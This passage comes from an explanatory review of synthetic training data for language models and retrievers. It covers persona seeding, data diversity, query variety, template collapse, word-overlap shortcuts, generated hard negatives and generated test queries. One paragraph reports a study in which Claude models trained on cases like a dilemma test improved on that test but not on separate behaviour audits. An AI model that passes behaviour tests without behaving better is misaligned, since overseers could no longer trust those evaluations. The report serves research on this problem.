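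### Drawing seeds from outside the model

Another approach is to leave as few of these choices as possible to the model. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from Nvidia that works this way. The developer defines a data set as a table. Some columns hold values drawn at random from a distribution the developer specifies, and others hold text that a model writes from a prompt that refers to those values. For the headphone reviews, one column could make 70% of the pairs wireless, and the next could choose the feature praised from a list that includes battery life only for wireless pairs. The developer can thus rule out implausible combinations in advance instead of deleting them afterwards. Before starting the full run, the developer generates a small preview, checks it for repetition and revises the columns.

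The tool can also draw people from Nemotron-Personas, a collection based on official statistics. For the United States, a statistical model first draws a person's attributes in realistic combinations from census tables, and a language model then writes the description. The collection has a million American records covering more than 560 occupations. A language model working without the census data failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages. *FALCON* also takes some of its seeds from human data. To make its database queries as complex as real ones, it draws the number of SQL keywords for each query from a set of human-written queries, and the generator typically comes within three keywords of the target.

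Personas based on official statistics have the right mix of ages and jobs, but they may still behave too much alike. Paglieri and colleagues had a language model answer a personality questionnaire as 100 personas from each of several sources, and compared the answers with those of 1,000 real people. The Nemotron personas covered 51.5% of the range of human answers. Personas from a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximise diversity covered 54.1%, and personas with only a name covered 28.1%. A fresh sample of real people covered about 91%.

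The researchers reached 62.9% with a program they had improved by automated trial and error. Like many of the other successful versions, it first uses a sampling formula to spread the personas evenly along each personality trait, then has a language model turn these positions into descriptions. Finding the program took 25 million model calls, although using it takes little compute.

Personas based on census data match a population's real proportions, which is useful if the trained model should work well for the typical user. But a sample of 100 such personas will contain few unusual people, and those may be the users on whom the model fails. Paglieri and colleagues recommend covering the full range first. A developer can later resample the personas to match any population, but resampling can't add rare cases that are missing.

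Filtering can shift even a carefully planned mix. Greco and colleagues generated 300,000 database queries and rejected about 68% of them for errors and poor quality. Such filters tend to remove difficult and rare cases. Suppose half of the headphone reviews are about wired pairs. If only 20% of these pass the filter while 80% of the wireless ones do, the share of wired pairs falls from 50% to 20%. The tool stores every draw next to the text, so a developer can count what survived and generate more of what is missing. This only works for details that have their own column, so it won't reveal gaps in anything nobody thought to vary.

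## Whether more varied data trains better models

More varied data usually trains a better model if the variety brings the data closer to the tasks the model will face. The gains are clearest when the data would otherwise be a few examples repeated with small changes. But extra variety can hurt, and the same change to a data set can improve a model on one test and make it worse on another.

### Varying the number of seeds

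In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) varied the diversity of a data set while keeping its size nearly constant. They had GPT-4.1 write new versions of problems from the training set of GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, and had GPT-5.2 solve them. Their seven data sets were each roughly the size of the original training set (about 7,400 problems) but drew on different numbers of original problems. The narrowest set used 0.1% of the originals, or about seven problems, with 999 new versions of each. The broadest used 10%, with nine new versions of each.

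The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each set and tested it on GSM8K's human-written test problems. Accuracy rose clearly with the number of seeds. It also rose for the 3B version, though that model already did well with fewer seeds. In an eighth set, GPT-4.1 rewrote every training problem once. Llama 3.2 1B did better after training on this set than on the original problems, so the narrow sets' low scores can't be due to model-written problems being bad in general.

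The paper also proposes a diversity measure that compares a data set with a reference set, here the eighth set. It turns all the problems into vectors and computes two average distances. For $d_{\text{nearest}}$, each generated problem is free to pair with the closest reference problem. For $d_{\text{matched}}$, the pairing has to use all the reference problems equally. With $\kappa$ as the average distance between reference problems, the score is

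$$\text{diversity}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{\text{matched}}-d_{\text{nearest}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

Suppose the reference set has two problems, one about trains and one about cakes, at a distance of 10. If a generated set contains the train problem twice, $d_{\text{nearest}}$ is 0, but $d_{\text{matched}}$ is 5 because one of the copies has to be paired with the cake problem. The average distance $\kappa$ is also 5, since it includes the distance of each problem to itself, so the diversity is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. A set with one problem of each kind would have a diversity of 1.

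Across the seven data sets, this score had a correlation of 0.973 with accuracy. But the sets differed mainly in the number of seeds, so any measure that rises steadily with that number would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether the score could rank data sets from different generators or prompts. The seeds also came from the same benchmark as the test, so each additional seed made the data more like the test as well as more varied.

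### Variety that moves away from the real data

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested what happens when generated data is varied but differs from the real data. They created seven levels of diversity for each of two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing five-sentence stories. To make the question data less varied, they replaced some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For the stories, they changed the number of topics the prompts drew from. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured each model's loss on real test examples. A lower loss means the model predicts the real text better.

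Loss fell as diversity rose on both tasks, but models trained on generated data always did worse than those trained on the same amount of real data. This was true even for the stories, where some generated sets were more varied than the real one. The generated stories differed from real ones in length, among other things, and the distance between the two distributions was several hundred times as large as for the question data. The most varied story set was also the furthest from the real stories, yet it gave better results than the narrow sets. The added variety apparently helped more than the somewhat larger mismatch hurt, but it couldn't make up for the mismatch that all the story sets had.

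The paper bases its recommendation of moderate diversity mostly on other experiments. In one, the researchers started with 2,204 real question-answer pairs and added generated ones. Less varied generated pairs helped more, especially with the 1B model. In another, they changed the number of generated questions per text. The 124M model got worse as diversity rose, while the 1B model first improved and then got worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with long texts and that more varied questions make the task even harder to learn.

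This is weak evidence for a general optimum at moderate diversity, because it comes from one task and from the two smaller models, one of which dates from 2019. In the story task, adding generated examples to a small real set made the models gradually worse, even though it made the data more varied at first. A developer with some real examples could test for this by training once with the generated data and once without it.

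### Several queries for the same document

In search data, variety can mean more documents or more varied queries for each document. In *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) studied varied queries. They took 8,000 documents from MS MARCO and had GPT-4o-mini write up to 20 queries for each with one of two prompts. In the paraphrase prompt, they asked for one main question in different wordings. In the varied prompt, they asked for queries in several formats, such as "how" and "why" questions, keywords, statements and comparisons, each about different information in the document.

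A separate model judged about half of the query pairs from the first prompt to be paraphrases, compared with about 4% from the second. Even the first prompt produced some variety, so the experiment compares moderate variety with high variety. For a document about a method of community planning, for example, the first prompt's queries included one about job opportunities and another about safe neighbourhoods.

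The researchers trained two retrievers, Contriever and RetroMAE, on five queries per document. The table shows nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. The first four tests are multi-hop, meaning many of their questions need facts from more than one place. BRIGHT contains searches that require reasoning, and TREC-DL contains real web searches over MS MARCO passages, the same kind of text as the training documents.

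| Test | Contriever: paraphrases | Contriever: varied | RetroMAE: paraphrases | RetroMAE: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelHopQA | 52.26 | 62.14 | 59.33 | 68.99 |
| HotpotQA | 52.58 | 56.55 | 50.25 | 55.96 |
| MuSiQue | 35.21 | 35.72 | 33.36 | 36.50 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.34 | 63.21 | 64.96 | 63.93 |
| BRIGHT (12 sets) | 7.89 | 9.14 | 7.15 | 8.02 |
| BEIR (14 sets) | 41.15 | 40.70 | 39.67 | 38.85 |
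| TREC-DL (2 sets) | 54.89 | 48.86 | 54.34 | 49.37 |

Training on varied queries raised scores by almost 10 points on NovelHopQA, which asks about passages in novels, but lowered them by 5 to 6 points on ordinary web searches. Web search scores fell because people searching the web mostly type short, plain queries, and much of the data from the varied prompt consists of other kinds.

An analysis of errors on NovelHopQA suggests that training on several queries about different parts of a document helps because the retriever relies less on a character's name. Feng and colleagues compared Contriever trained on one query per document with Contriever trained on three. The three-query version put a correct passage first for 522 questions that the one-query version got wrong, and the reverse happened for 187. In 87% of the 522 cases, the one-query version had found the right book but the wrong passage.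 For a question about what Leopold Bloom is accused of being, for example, it returned a passage that only mentions Bloom.

More queries per document were not always better. The next table shows Contriever's scores as the number of varied queries rises.

| Queries per document | NovelHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | BEIR | TREC-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.67 | 53.33 | 37.01 | 68.32 | 39.41 | 51.50 |
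| 2 | 58.88 | 55.40 | 37.05 | 66.03 | 40.72 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 62.14 | 56.55 | 35.72 | 63.21 | 40.70 | 48.86 |
| 10 | 63.29 | 55.61 | 34.67 | 61.96 | 39.56 | 47.22 |
| 20 | 64.37 | 54.93 | 32.75 | 58.01 | 38.35 | 44.37 |

The score on NovelHopQA keeps rising up to 20 queries, while the score on 2WikiMultihopQA falls by more than 10 points. Part of that drop may come from bad keyword queries rather than from variety. In the paper's example, the later queries include "Community impact" and "Performance improvement", which would fit thousands of documents. But bad queries can't explain all of the drop, because the score starts to fall with the second query.

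In all these runs, more queries also meant more training pairs. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the total at 80,000 pairs and varied the number of documents and queries per document. With 8,000 documents and ten queries each, Contriever's multi-hop average was 53.88, slightly higher than the 52.77 with 80,000 documents and one query each. But its BEIR average fell from 41.43 to 39.56, and its TREC-DL average fell from 52.94 to 47.22. The smaller document set needed only a tenth as many calls to the generator, because one call produces all the queries for a document, but the larger set was the better choice for a general search engine.

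With a single query per document, the varied prompt did worse than the paraphrase prompt on NovelHopQA (50.30 against 54.33). The researchers conclude that the gain comes from having different queries about the same document. But their procedure always kept the first queries in the list, and the varied prompt starts with "what" questions, so the data set with one query per document was probably quite uniform. A single query in a randomly chosen format might still give some of the same benefit.

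### Does query complexity explain the difference?

Feng and colleagues propose that varied training data helps with complex queries and hurts with simple ones. They measure complexity by the number of different content words in a query, leaving out common words such as "the" and "is". The basil query from the first section, "What is the most common cause of yellow leaves in potted basil?", has about six. When a query has many content words, no single word identifies the right document, so the retriever has to use the meaning of the whole query. When a query has only a few distinctive words, matching those may be enough, and varied training data helps less.

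The averages fit this idea. Queries average 11.64 content words in NovelHopQA, about 8.6 in MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and 6.34 in 2WikiMultihopQA. The correlation between content words and the benefit of variety was about 0.95 or higher in all 14 of the researchers' comparisons. But each correlation is based on four data sets, two of which have almost the same number of content words. The comparisons also all use the same four data sets, so they are not independent.

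The paper's full results cover 31 data sets. The table shows how many data sets each retriever improved on when the number of varied queries rose from 1 to 20.

| Content words per query | Data sets | Contriever improved | RetroMAE improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 to 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| More than 10 | 15 | 12 | 11 |

The rule holds up fairly well as a rough guide, but less well for predicting how results change as the number of content words rises. Contriever got worse on only three data sets with more than 10 content words per query, which cover economics, psychology and sustainable living. These have 46 to 48 content words per query, far more than NovelHopQA.

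The cause may be the type of query rather than its complexity. Queries with few content words tend to be short, search-engine-style questions, while the longest queries are forum posts, programming tasks or arguments. A retriever trained on one plain question per document has never seen anything like a forum post, so it may benefit from seeing more kinds of text. Counting content words can't distinguish this explanation from the one the researchers prefer, because longer queries contain more of them.

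The pattern also did not hold when Mistral 7B wrote the queries instead of GPT-4o-mini. Varied queries did better on all four multi-hop tests, with the largest gain on 2WikiMultihopQA (2.20 points), where the rule predicts a loss, and the smallest on NovelHopQA (0.73 points), where it predicts the largest gain. With GPT-4o-mini's queries and a newer retriever, Qwen3-Embedding, varied queries again did better on all four, by 1.94 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 9.90 on NovelHopQA. The paper counts both results as support for its principle because variety helped on average, but they contradict the advice to avoid variety for simple queries. A developer would do better to try two or three different numbers of queries on a sample of real searches than to rely on a threshold.

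### Gains on one task and losses on another

Adding a new kind of example is another way to make a data set more varied. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* examines this for general embedding models, which handle classification, clustering and other tasks as well as search. Its generated data contains different kinds of text pairs, distinguished by the lengths of the two texts. For example, a short query paired with a long document resembles search, and a long text paired with a short one resembles classification.

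The generated data as a whole was useful. Added to public training data, it raised the average score of Mistral 7B v0.2 on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 embedding data sets, from 65.4 to 66.9. To find out which kinds were responsible, the researchers took four of them and trained a model on each of the 16 possible combinations, from none to all four. Every kind is present in eight of these combinations and absent from the other eight, so its influence is

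$$\text{influence}=\text{mean score of the 8 models with it}-\text{mean score of the 8 models without it}$$

This design is more informative than adding each kind once, because it averages over the other data in the mix.

The gains were confined to a few tasks. Pairs of a long and a short text raised classification scores by 6.65 points and clustering scores by 1.19 points. Within clustering, only two data sets had statistically significant gains, one of StackExchange posts and one of research papers. Pairs of a short query and a long document improved reranking (sorting a list of search results) by 0.27 points but lowered scores for judging sentence similarity by 1.34. Pairs of two short texts did not significantly improve any category. The researchers found similar trade-offs with a smaller embedding model and with data from a smaller generator.

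With eight models on each side, the tests could have missed small benefits. Because there were so many tests, a few of the significant results may also be due to chance, though the large gain in classification is unlikely to be. Overall, the results are evidence against adding kinds of data just to make the mix more diverse. A model's average benchmark score can rise even if it gets worse at the one task a developer cares about.

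### Uniform formats in pretraining data

Variety also matters in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had small language models rewrite web pages as maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or tutorials. They then trained new models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original text, and averaged their results on 12 benchmarks.

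Mixing original pages with rewritten text worked better than using either alone. Models trained only on the original pages scored 11.82 and those trained only on tutorials scored 12.32, but an even mix scored 14.30. Adding original pages to maths problems made little difference (15.31, against 15.20 without them). The original pages mostly helped with everyday reasoning and language understanding, which the rewritten text taught less well. The exact proportion made little difference. With the best generator, average scores stayed between 16.7 and 16.8 for rewritten shares from 60% to 90%.

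The format also mattered. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the company DatologyAI, reported strong results from rewritten web text but did not release its data. Niklaus and colleagues tested two of its prompts. The prompt to continue a page scored 13.73 and the prompt to write a summary scored 13.01, both below the 13.77 of DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text. All four structured formats beat DCLM. But the researchers tested each prompt by itself, so their results are weak evidence of how the complete *BeyondWeb* data would perform.

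A structured format risks what the paper calls template collapse, where a generator follows the format so consistently that its outputs become nearly uniform. The researchers noticed this when comparing two generators of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 maths problems from each, every Qwen 3 output had a problem and a solution, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet SmolLM2's data trained better models. Among Qwen 3's outputs, 115 began with the same introductory text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times.

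A larger check covered six generators and 10,000 maths problems from each. Two outputs counted as having the same opening if their first ten characters matched, a looser standard that finds more repetition. The scores in the table are averages over all four formats.

| Generator | Score of trained models | Different openings | Outputs with the most common opening | Correct equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
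| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 3,733 | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 7,619 | 78.9% |

The best and worst generators fit the idea that uniform openings are harmful, but the four in between do not. Falcon 3 came second with only 476 different openings, and Gemma 3 came second to last with almost as many as SmolLM2. A ten-character opening is also a poor guide to a text's content. Qwen 3's usual opening is the label "Problem:", which could introduce thousands of different problems.

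The researchers conclude that diversity matters more than following the format, but SmolLM2's advantage has at least two other possible explanations. The researchers point out that its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. It also often failed to follow the instruction to write a maths problem. About 23% of its outputs contained no digits, and one "problem" printed in the paper was a question about who the architect Paul Revere Williams was. Such outputs are questions and answers about the page, so training on them may improve reading comprehension. SmolLM2's lead over Qwen 3 was largest on SQuAD v2, a reading test that accounts for about half of the difference in their average scores.

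A diversity measure did not predict the results well either. Using Vendi scores based on meaning, the paper reports a statistically significant but weak rank correlation of −0.29 between consistent formatting and the performance of the trained models. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.08, so consistency accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the rankings, which is too little to choose a generator by. A developer can still use the count of identical openings as a simple warning sign, since 7,619 of them are a good reason to read a sample of the outputs.

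### Training on cases that resemble the test

Narrow data can also make a model look better than it is. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried to make older Claude models behave better by training them directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different situation, cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

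The comparison doesn't measure diversity, because the two kinds of training differed in how closely their data resembled the test and in what they taught. But it reveals a weakness in experiments that draw training and test examples from the same source, as the GSM8K experiment did. A model can score well on such a test by learning the pattern the examples share. Only a test with a different format or source can show whether it has learned more than that.

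## How shared words between query and document become a shortcut

Queries and documents share words because the generator writes each query from the document. This overlap becomes a shortcut when the negatives share few of the query's words.

### How overlap gets into the training pairs

Every word of the basil query from the first section except "what" comes from the first sentence of its source document. The model had to write a query that the passage answers, and the surest way to do that is to turn one of the passage's sentences into a question. Somebody with a sick plant hasn't read the passage and may use different words, such as "why is my herb plant going pale".

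In-batch negatives are about unrelated topics, such as bicycle tyres or tax returns, so in a typical training example the positive shares most of the query's words and the negatives share hardly any.

Two simple measures express this. One is the Jaccard similarity from the section on repetition, here for single words: the number of words in both texts divided by the number in either. The other is the share of the query's words that also occur in the document. If $Q$ and $D$ are the sets of different words in the query and the document, it is

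$$\text{share}(Q,D)=\frac{|Q\cap D|}{|Q|}$$

The basil query has 12 different words and the full passage has 25, with 11 words in both. The Jaccard similarity is 11/26, or 0.42, and the share of query words found in the passage is 11/12, or 0.92. The share is usually more useful for search, because Jaccard similarity falls as documents get longer. Adding 100 new words to the passage would lower its Jaccard similarity to 0.09 but leave the share at 0.92.

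Words like "the" and "of" inflate both measures. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which trains a retriever for indirectly worded queries, therefore counts only content words. It defines these as words of more than three letters, excluding very common ones such as "what" and "most". By this definition, the basil query has six content words, and all six are in the passage.

| Query | Document | Content words found |
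|---|---|---|
| "What is the most common cause of yellow leaves in potted basil?" | Basil passage | 6 of 6 |
| Same query | "Yellow leaves in potted lemon trees usually point to a lack of iron." | 3 of 6 |
| Same query | A passage about bicycle tyres | 0 of 6 |
| "why is my herb plant going pale" | Basil passage | 0 of 4 |

For the query in the last row, a system that only matches content words would rank the basil passage no higher than the one about bicycles.

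### Why the negatives matter

Suppose a retriever does nothing but measure overlap and uses the result as its similarity score. With one positive and one negative, the contrastive loss from the first section becomes

$$L=\ln\left(1+e^{(s^--s^+)/\tau}\right)$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the positive and the negative. If the positive has an overlap of 0.6, the negative has 0.1 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.02, the exponent is −25. The loss is then about $e^{-25}$, or 0.000000000014. This retriever knows nothing about meaning, yet training has almost nothing left to correct.

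Adding more random negatives barely helps. Even a million of them, each with an overlap of 0.1, would raise the loss only to 0.000014.

If the negative also has an overlap of 0.6, the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the same as for a random guess between the two. The retriever can then reduce the loss only by using something other than overlap. The size of the correction depends on the gradient, which is $(1-p)/\tau$ for the positive's score, where $p$ is the probability of picking the positive. The gradient is 25 when the negative has an overlap of 0.6 and less than a billionth when it has an overlap of 0.1.

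A negative on a similar topic may not prevent the shortcut. The lemon-tree passage was a hard negative in the first section, but it contains only half of the query's content words. If the score is the share of content words, the basil passage scores 1 and the lemon-tree passage 0.5, so the loss is again about $e^{-25}$. A much harder negative would be the invented sentence "Yellow leaves are common in potted basil and, whatever the cause, are safe to cut off." It doesn't answer the question, but it contains all six content words, so it also scores 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$.

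This arithmetic shows only that training doesn't discourage word matching. A real retriever starts from a pretrained language model that already represents some meaning, and matching by meaning would also give a low loss on these pairs. Experiments are needed to show which of the two a retriever learns.

### Word matching in trained retrievers

*What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2022) examined DPR, an early retriever built on the language model BERT. The researchers fed DPR's question and passage vectors into BERT's output layer, which turns vectors into word probabilities, and checked how highly it ranked the words that a question shared with its passage. When they used BERT's vectors from before retrieval training, 16% of the shared words were among the 20 most probable words for the question and 8% were among the 20 most probable for the passage. After training,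 the figures were 63% and 53%.

Training made shared words much more prominent, but DPR did not rely on them alone. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the words it favoured included "justices" and "nine", neither of which was in the question.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested several retrievers on pairs of documents that differed only in whether they wrote a name as it appeared in the question. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one document used "Seyhun" and the other used "Houshang Seyhoun" for the same architect. Both gave his date of birth. Across 250 such questions, the retrievers clearly preferred the document with the matching name.

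In a harsher test, one document repeated the name from the question but lacked the answer. The other gave the answer in a single sentence, with four unrelated sentences on either side. Eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. ReasonIR-8B, which is much larger than most of the others, did best. Word matching explains only part of this failure, because retrievers also favour shorter documents and names mentioned at the start, and the document without the answer had both advantages. In a fairer comparison, where the two documents differed only in their first sentence, some retrievers clearly preferred the one with the answer.

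Retrievers also have shortcuts other than word overlap. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding, favour passages that name the answer the model already treats as likely, even when the passage states the wrong relation between that answer and the subject of the question. Removing shared words from the training pairs would not necessarily fix this bias.

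### The same shortcut in human-written data

DPR learned from questions that people wrote, so the overlap shortcut doesn't depend on generated data. Researchers have studied it most closely in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is.

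The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but does not entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models would get such cases wrong because of MNLI, the standard training set. Among its pairs with complete overlap, 2,158 supported the rule that overlap means entailment and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise, as in the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care", so a model could treat them as a separate pattern and keep the rule.

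HANS tests this with examples built from sentence templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. Four models that had done well on MNLI's own test were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT never detected that subject and object had been swapped, even though other research had shown that it can tell them apart. Little in its training data had required that ability.

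The way people wrote the data may explain the overlap. Crowdworkers received a premise and had to write a sentence that followed from it. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that they reused the premise's words to save effort. A generator that writes a query from a passage has a similar task.

However, HANS may exaggerate the problem because its sentences are unusual in other ways. One example is "Probably the artists saw the authors". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared non-entailment examples from HANS with MNLI examples in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. Models got 56.2% of the HANS examples right and 93.6% of the MNLI ones.

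In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on another human-written set. They grouped the test examples by the share of the hypothesis's words that were also in the premise. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent for each group.

| Hypothesis words found in the premise | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
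| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The tendency to accept overlapping pairs is severe only when every word matches. The opposite error, rejecting true pairs that share few words, occurs across a much wider range of overlap. This second error is probably more important for search, because it means missing a passage about basil when the user writes about a pale herb plant. The three bias-reduction methods the researchers tested helped with complete overlap but not with low overlap.

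They also found that BERT had no such bias before training on the task. The bias appeared after only a few examples, and balancing the examples by overlap partly prevented it.

### Does generated data make it worse?

Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected the answer to their paper's title, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, to be yes. They trained Llama 2 7B to write examples in the style of MNLI and used it to generate about 1.8 million. They then took six classifiers, also based on Llama 2 7B, that had already been trained on between zero and 391,722 human-written examples, and trained each one further on up to 73,080 examples, either generated or human-written. If generated data strengthened the word-overlap shortcut, accuracy should have risen on MNLI and fallen on HANS.

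This happened clearly with only one of the six classifiers. Another lost accuracy on HANS, but its accuracy did not fall steadily as the amount of generated data grew. In most settings, generated examples gave somewhat worse results on HANS than the same number of human-written ones. Zhang and Pavlick conclude that the difference exists but is smaller than they had expected.

Their counts of pairs with complete overlap suggest why. The last row of the table is calculated from those counts.

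| | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment pairs with complete overlap | 1.64% | 3.85% |
| Neutral pairs with complete overlap | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Contradiction pairs with complete overlap | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Share of all complete-overlap pairs that are entailment | 90% | 92% |

Complete overlap was more than twice as common in the generated data but hardly more reliable as a sign of entailment, and a shortcut depends on how well a feature separates the labels. Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased set in which every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. After training on this set, the classifiers' accuracy on the HANS examples where the overlap rule fails dropped towards zero.

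Search data with random negatives is probably closer to the biased set than to the ordinary generated one, because nearly every positive shares many words with its query and nearly every negative shares few. The null result is therefore weak evidence that generated search data is safe. It also comes from one task and one 2023 model, which had learned to imitate human-written pairs.

*Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes a family of Romanian language models, two of which produce embeddings. The embedding models trained on about 1.2 million generated, search-like pairs, such as a short topic and its expansion, or a question and its answer. Rotaru writes that many of these pairs share a lot of vocabulary, names and phrasing, which a model can exploit without understanding the meaning. For each pair, the model had to pick the right partner from 48 candidates. The other 47 were mostly about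 unrelated subjects, and the data contained no deliberately chosen hard negatives.

The smaller model eventually picked the right partner 96% of the time and the larger one 98%. Their losses fell to 0.088 and 0.069. A model that gave all 48 candidates the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 48$, or 3.87. Accuracy hardly improved over the last 40% of training. Rotaru treats the high accuracy as a sign that the task was too easy, and recommends hard negatives and larger sets of candidates.

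However, Rotaru didn't test how much the models relied on shared words. In a small check with ten separately worded passages on five subjects, both models matched every passage with its partner, so they had probably learned something about topics too. Running BM25 on the same 48 candidates would be an easy way to measure how well word matching alone performs.

Retrievers trained on generated queries are also not generally worse than those trained on human ones. Lyu and colleagues found almost no difference on BEIR (see the first section). *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) reports a similar result with about 56,000 queries of each kind for MS MARCO passages. On two sets of real web searches, neither kind of query produced consistently better retrievers. A retriever with a good average score could still do poorly on queries that share few words with the right document,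 particularly since BM25 does well on much of BEIR.

### Hard negatives written by a model

If random negatives are too easy, a developer can ask a language model to write harder ones. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) compared this with the usual method, mining, which searches a collection for documents that look relevant but aren't labelled relevant. Sinha had four language models write five misleading passages for each query in 10,000 MS MARCO examples, then trained a small retriever on each set of negatives.

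| Source of the hard negatives | Average nDCG@10 on ten BEIR collections |
|---|---|
| Mined with BM25 | 0.359 |
| Mined with a neural ranking model | 0.366 |
| Generated, all four models together | 0.292 |
| Generated, one model at a time | 0.247 to 0.314 |

(The 0.314 is doubtful, because on at least seven of the ten collections the paper reports exactly the same scores for that generator as for a mixture of its negatives and negatives from BM25.) Adding generated negatives to mined ones didn't beat the best mined set either.

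Sinha found that the generated negatives mostly had cosine similarities close to 1 with the queries and positives, while the mined negatives covered a much wider range. Some of the generated negatives may therefore have answered the query, in which case training pushed relevant passages away from it.

The retriever may also have learned to recognise machine-written text, though Sinha did not test this. The positives in this experiment came from MS MARCO's web pages and the negatives from a language model, so rejecting anything that reads like model output would work in training. It would be useless on BEIR, whose documents were written by people.

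Retrievers can pick up on whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) used passages in two versions, one written by a person and one that Llama 2 had rewritten with the same meaning. They trained four retrievers on each version of two data sets, then ranked both versions together. In all eight comparisons, training on the rewritten passages shifted the top results towards machine-written text. After training on human text, Contriever ranked the human version of the right passage first for 42% of questions in a set of Google questions, and the rewritten version first for 15%. After training on rewritten text, the figures were 22% and 37%.

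The machine-written passages in that experiment were positives, so it supports the explanation for Sinha's result only indirectly. If authorship is the problem, a developer could avoid it by having the same model write both the positive and the negative, as Wang and colleagues did for their search data. But the model may still write the two slightly differently, for example by making the misleading passages vaguer.

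### Test queries written from documents

A developer who also generates the test queries may not notice that a retriever relies on shared words. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated and real questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university. Google's NotebookLM wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. In a survey, 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed to ask.

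The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", while a student wrote "Session end date?" The generated questions were spread over 165 sources. Almost half of the students' questions could not be answered from a fixed page or document, either because they needed live or personal information or because they were too vague. The rest came from only 53 sources, and a quarter of those questions concerned the academic calendar.

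The next table shows how often the right source appeared in the first five results for the 165 student questions that had one. A dense retriever compares vectors, as described in the first section.

| System | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever in ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense retriever in Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
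| Dense retriever plus BM25 in Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |
| Always the five most requested pages | 23.3% | 54.5% | – |

Adding BM25 to the Qdrant system improved the result by almost five points on the generated questions but did not help on the students' questions, where the two scores, 52.7% and 54.5%, differ by only three questions. A developer who relied on the generated questions would have chosen a much slower system with no benefit to students. The last row shows that always returning the same five pages worked as well for students as any of the retrievers.

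The study doesn't isolate the effect of copied words, because Kucia and Gawlik didn't measure overlap and the two sets of questions also differ in length, subject and clarity. Except in unclear cases, a single annotator, one of two, chose which source counted as correct for each student question. Still, BM25 helped only with the generated questions, as one would expect if they reused more of the documents' wording.

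Generated test queries can be good enough to rank search systems. In 2023, the deep learning track at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, used both real queries and queries generated by T5 and GPT-4. The *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the systems ranked in a similar order on both. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that the same systems tended to score higher on generated queries, and that GPT-4's queries favoured systems built on GPT-4. The overview, by contrast, found T5's queries harder than real ones. So even where generated queries rank systems correctly, the scores are a poor estimate of how well a system will serve its users.

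### When word matching is correct

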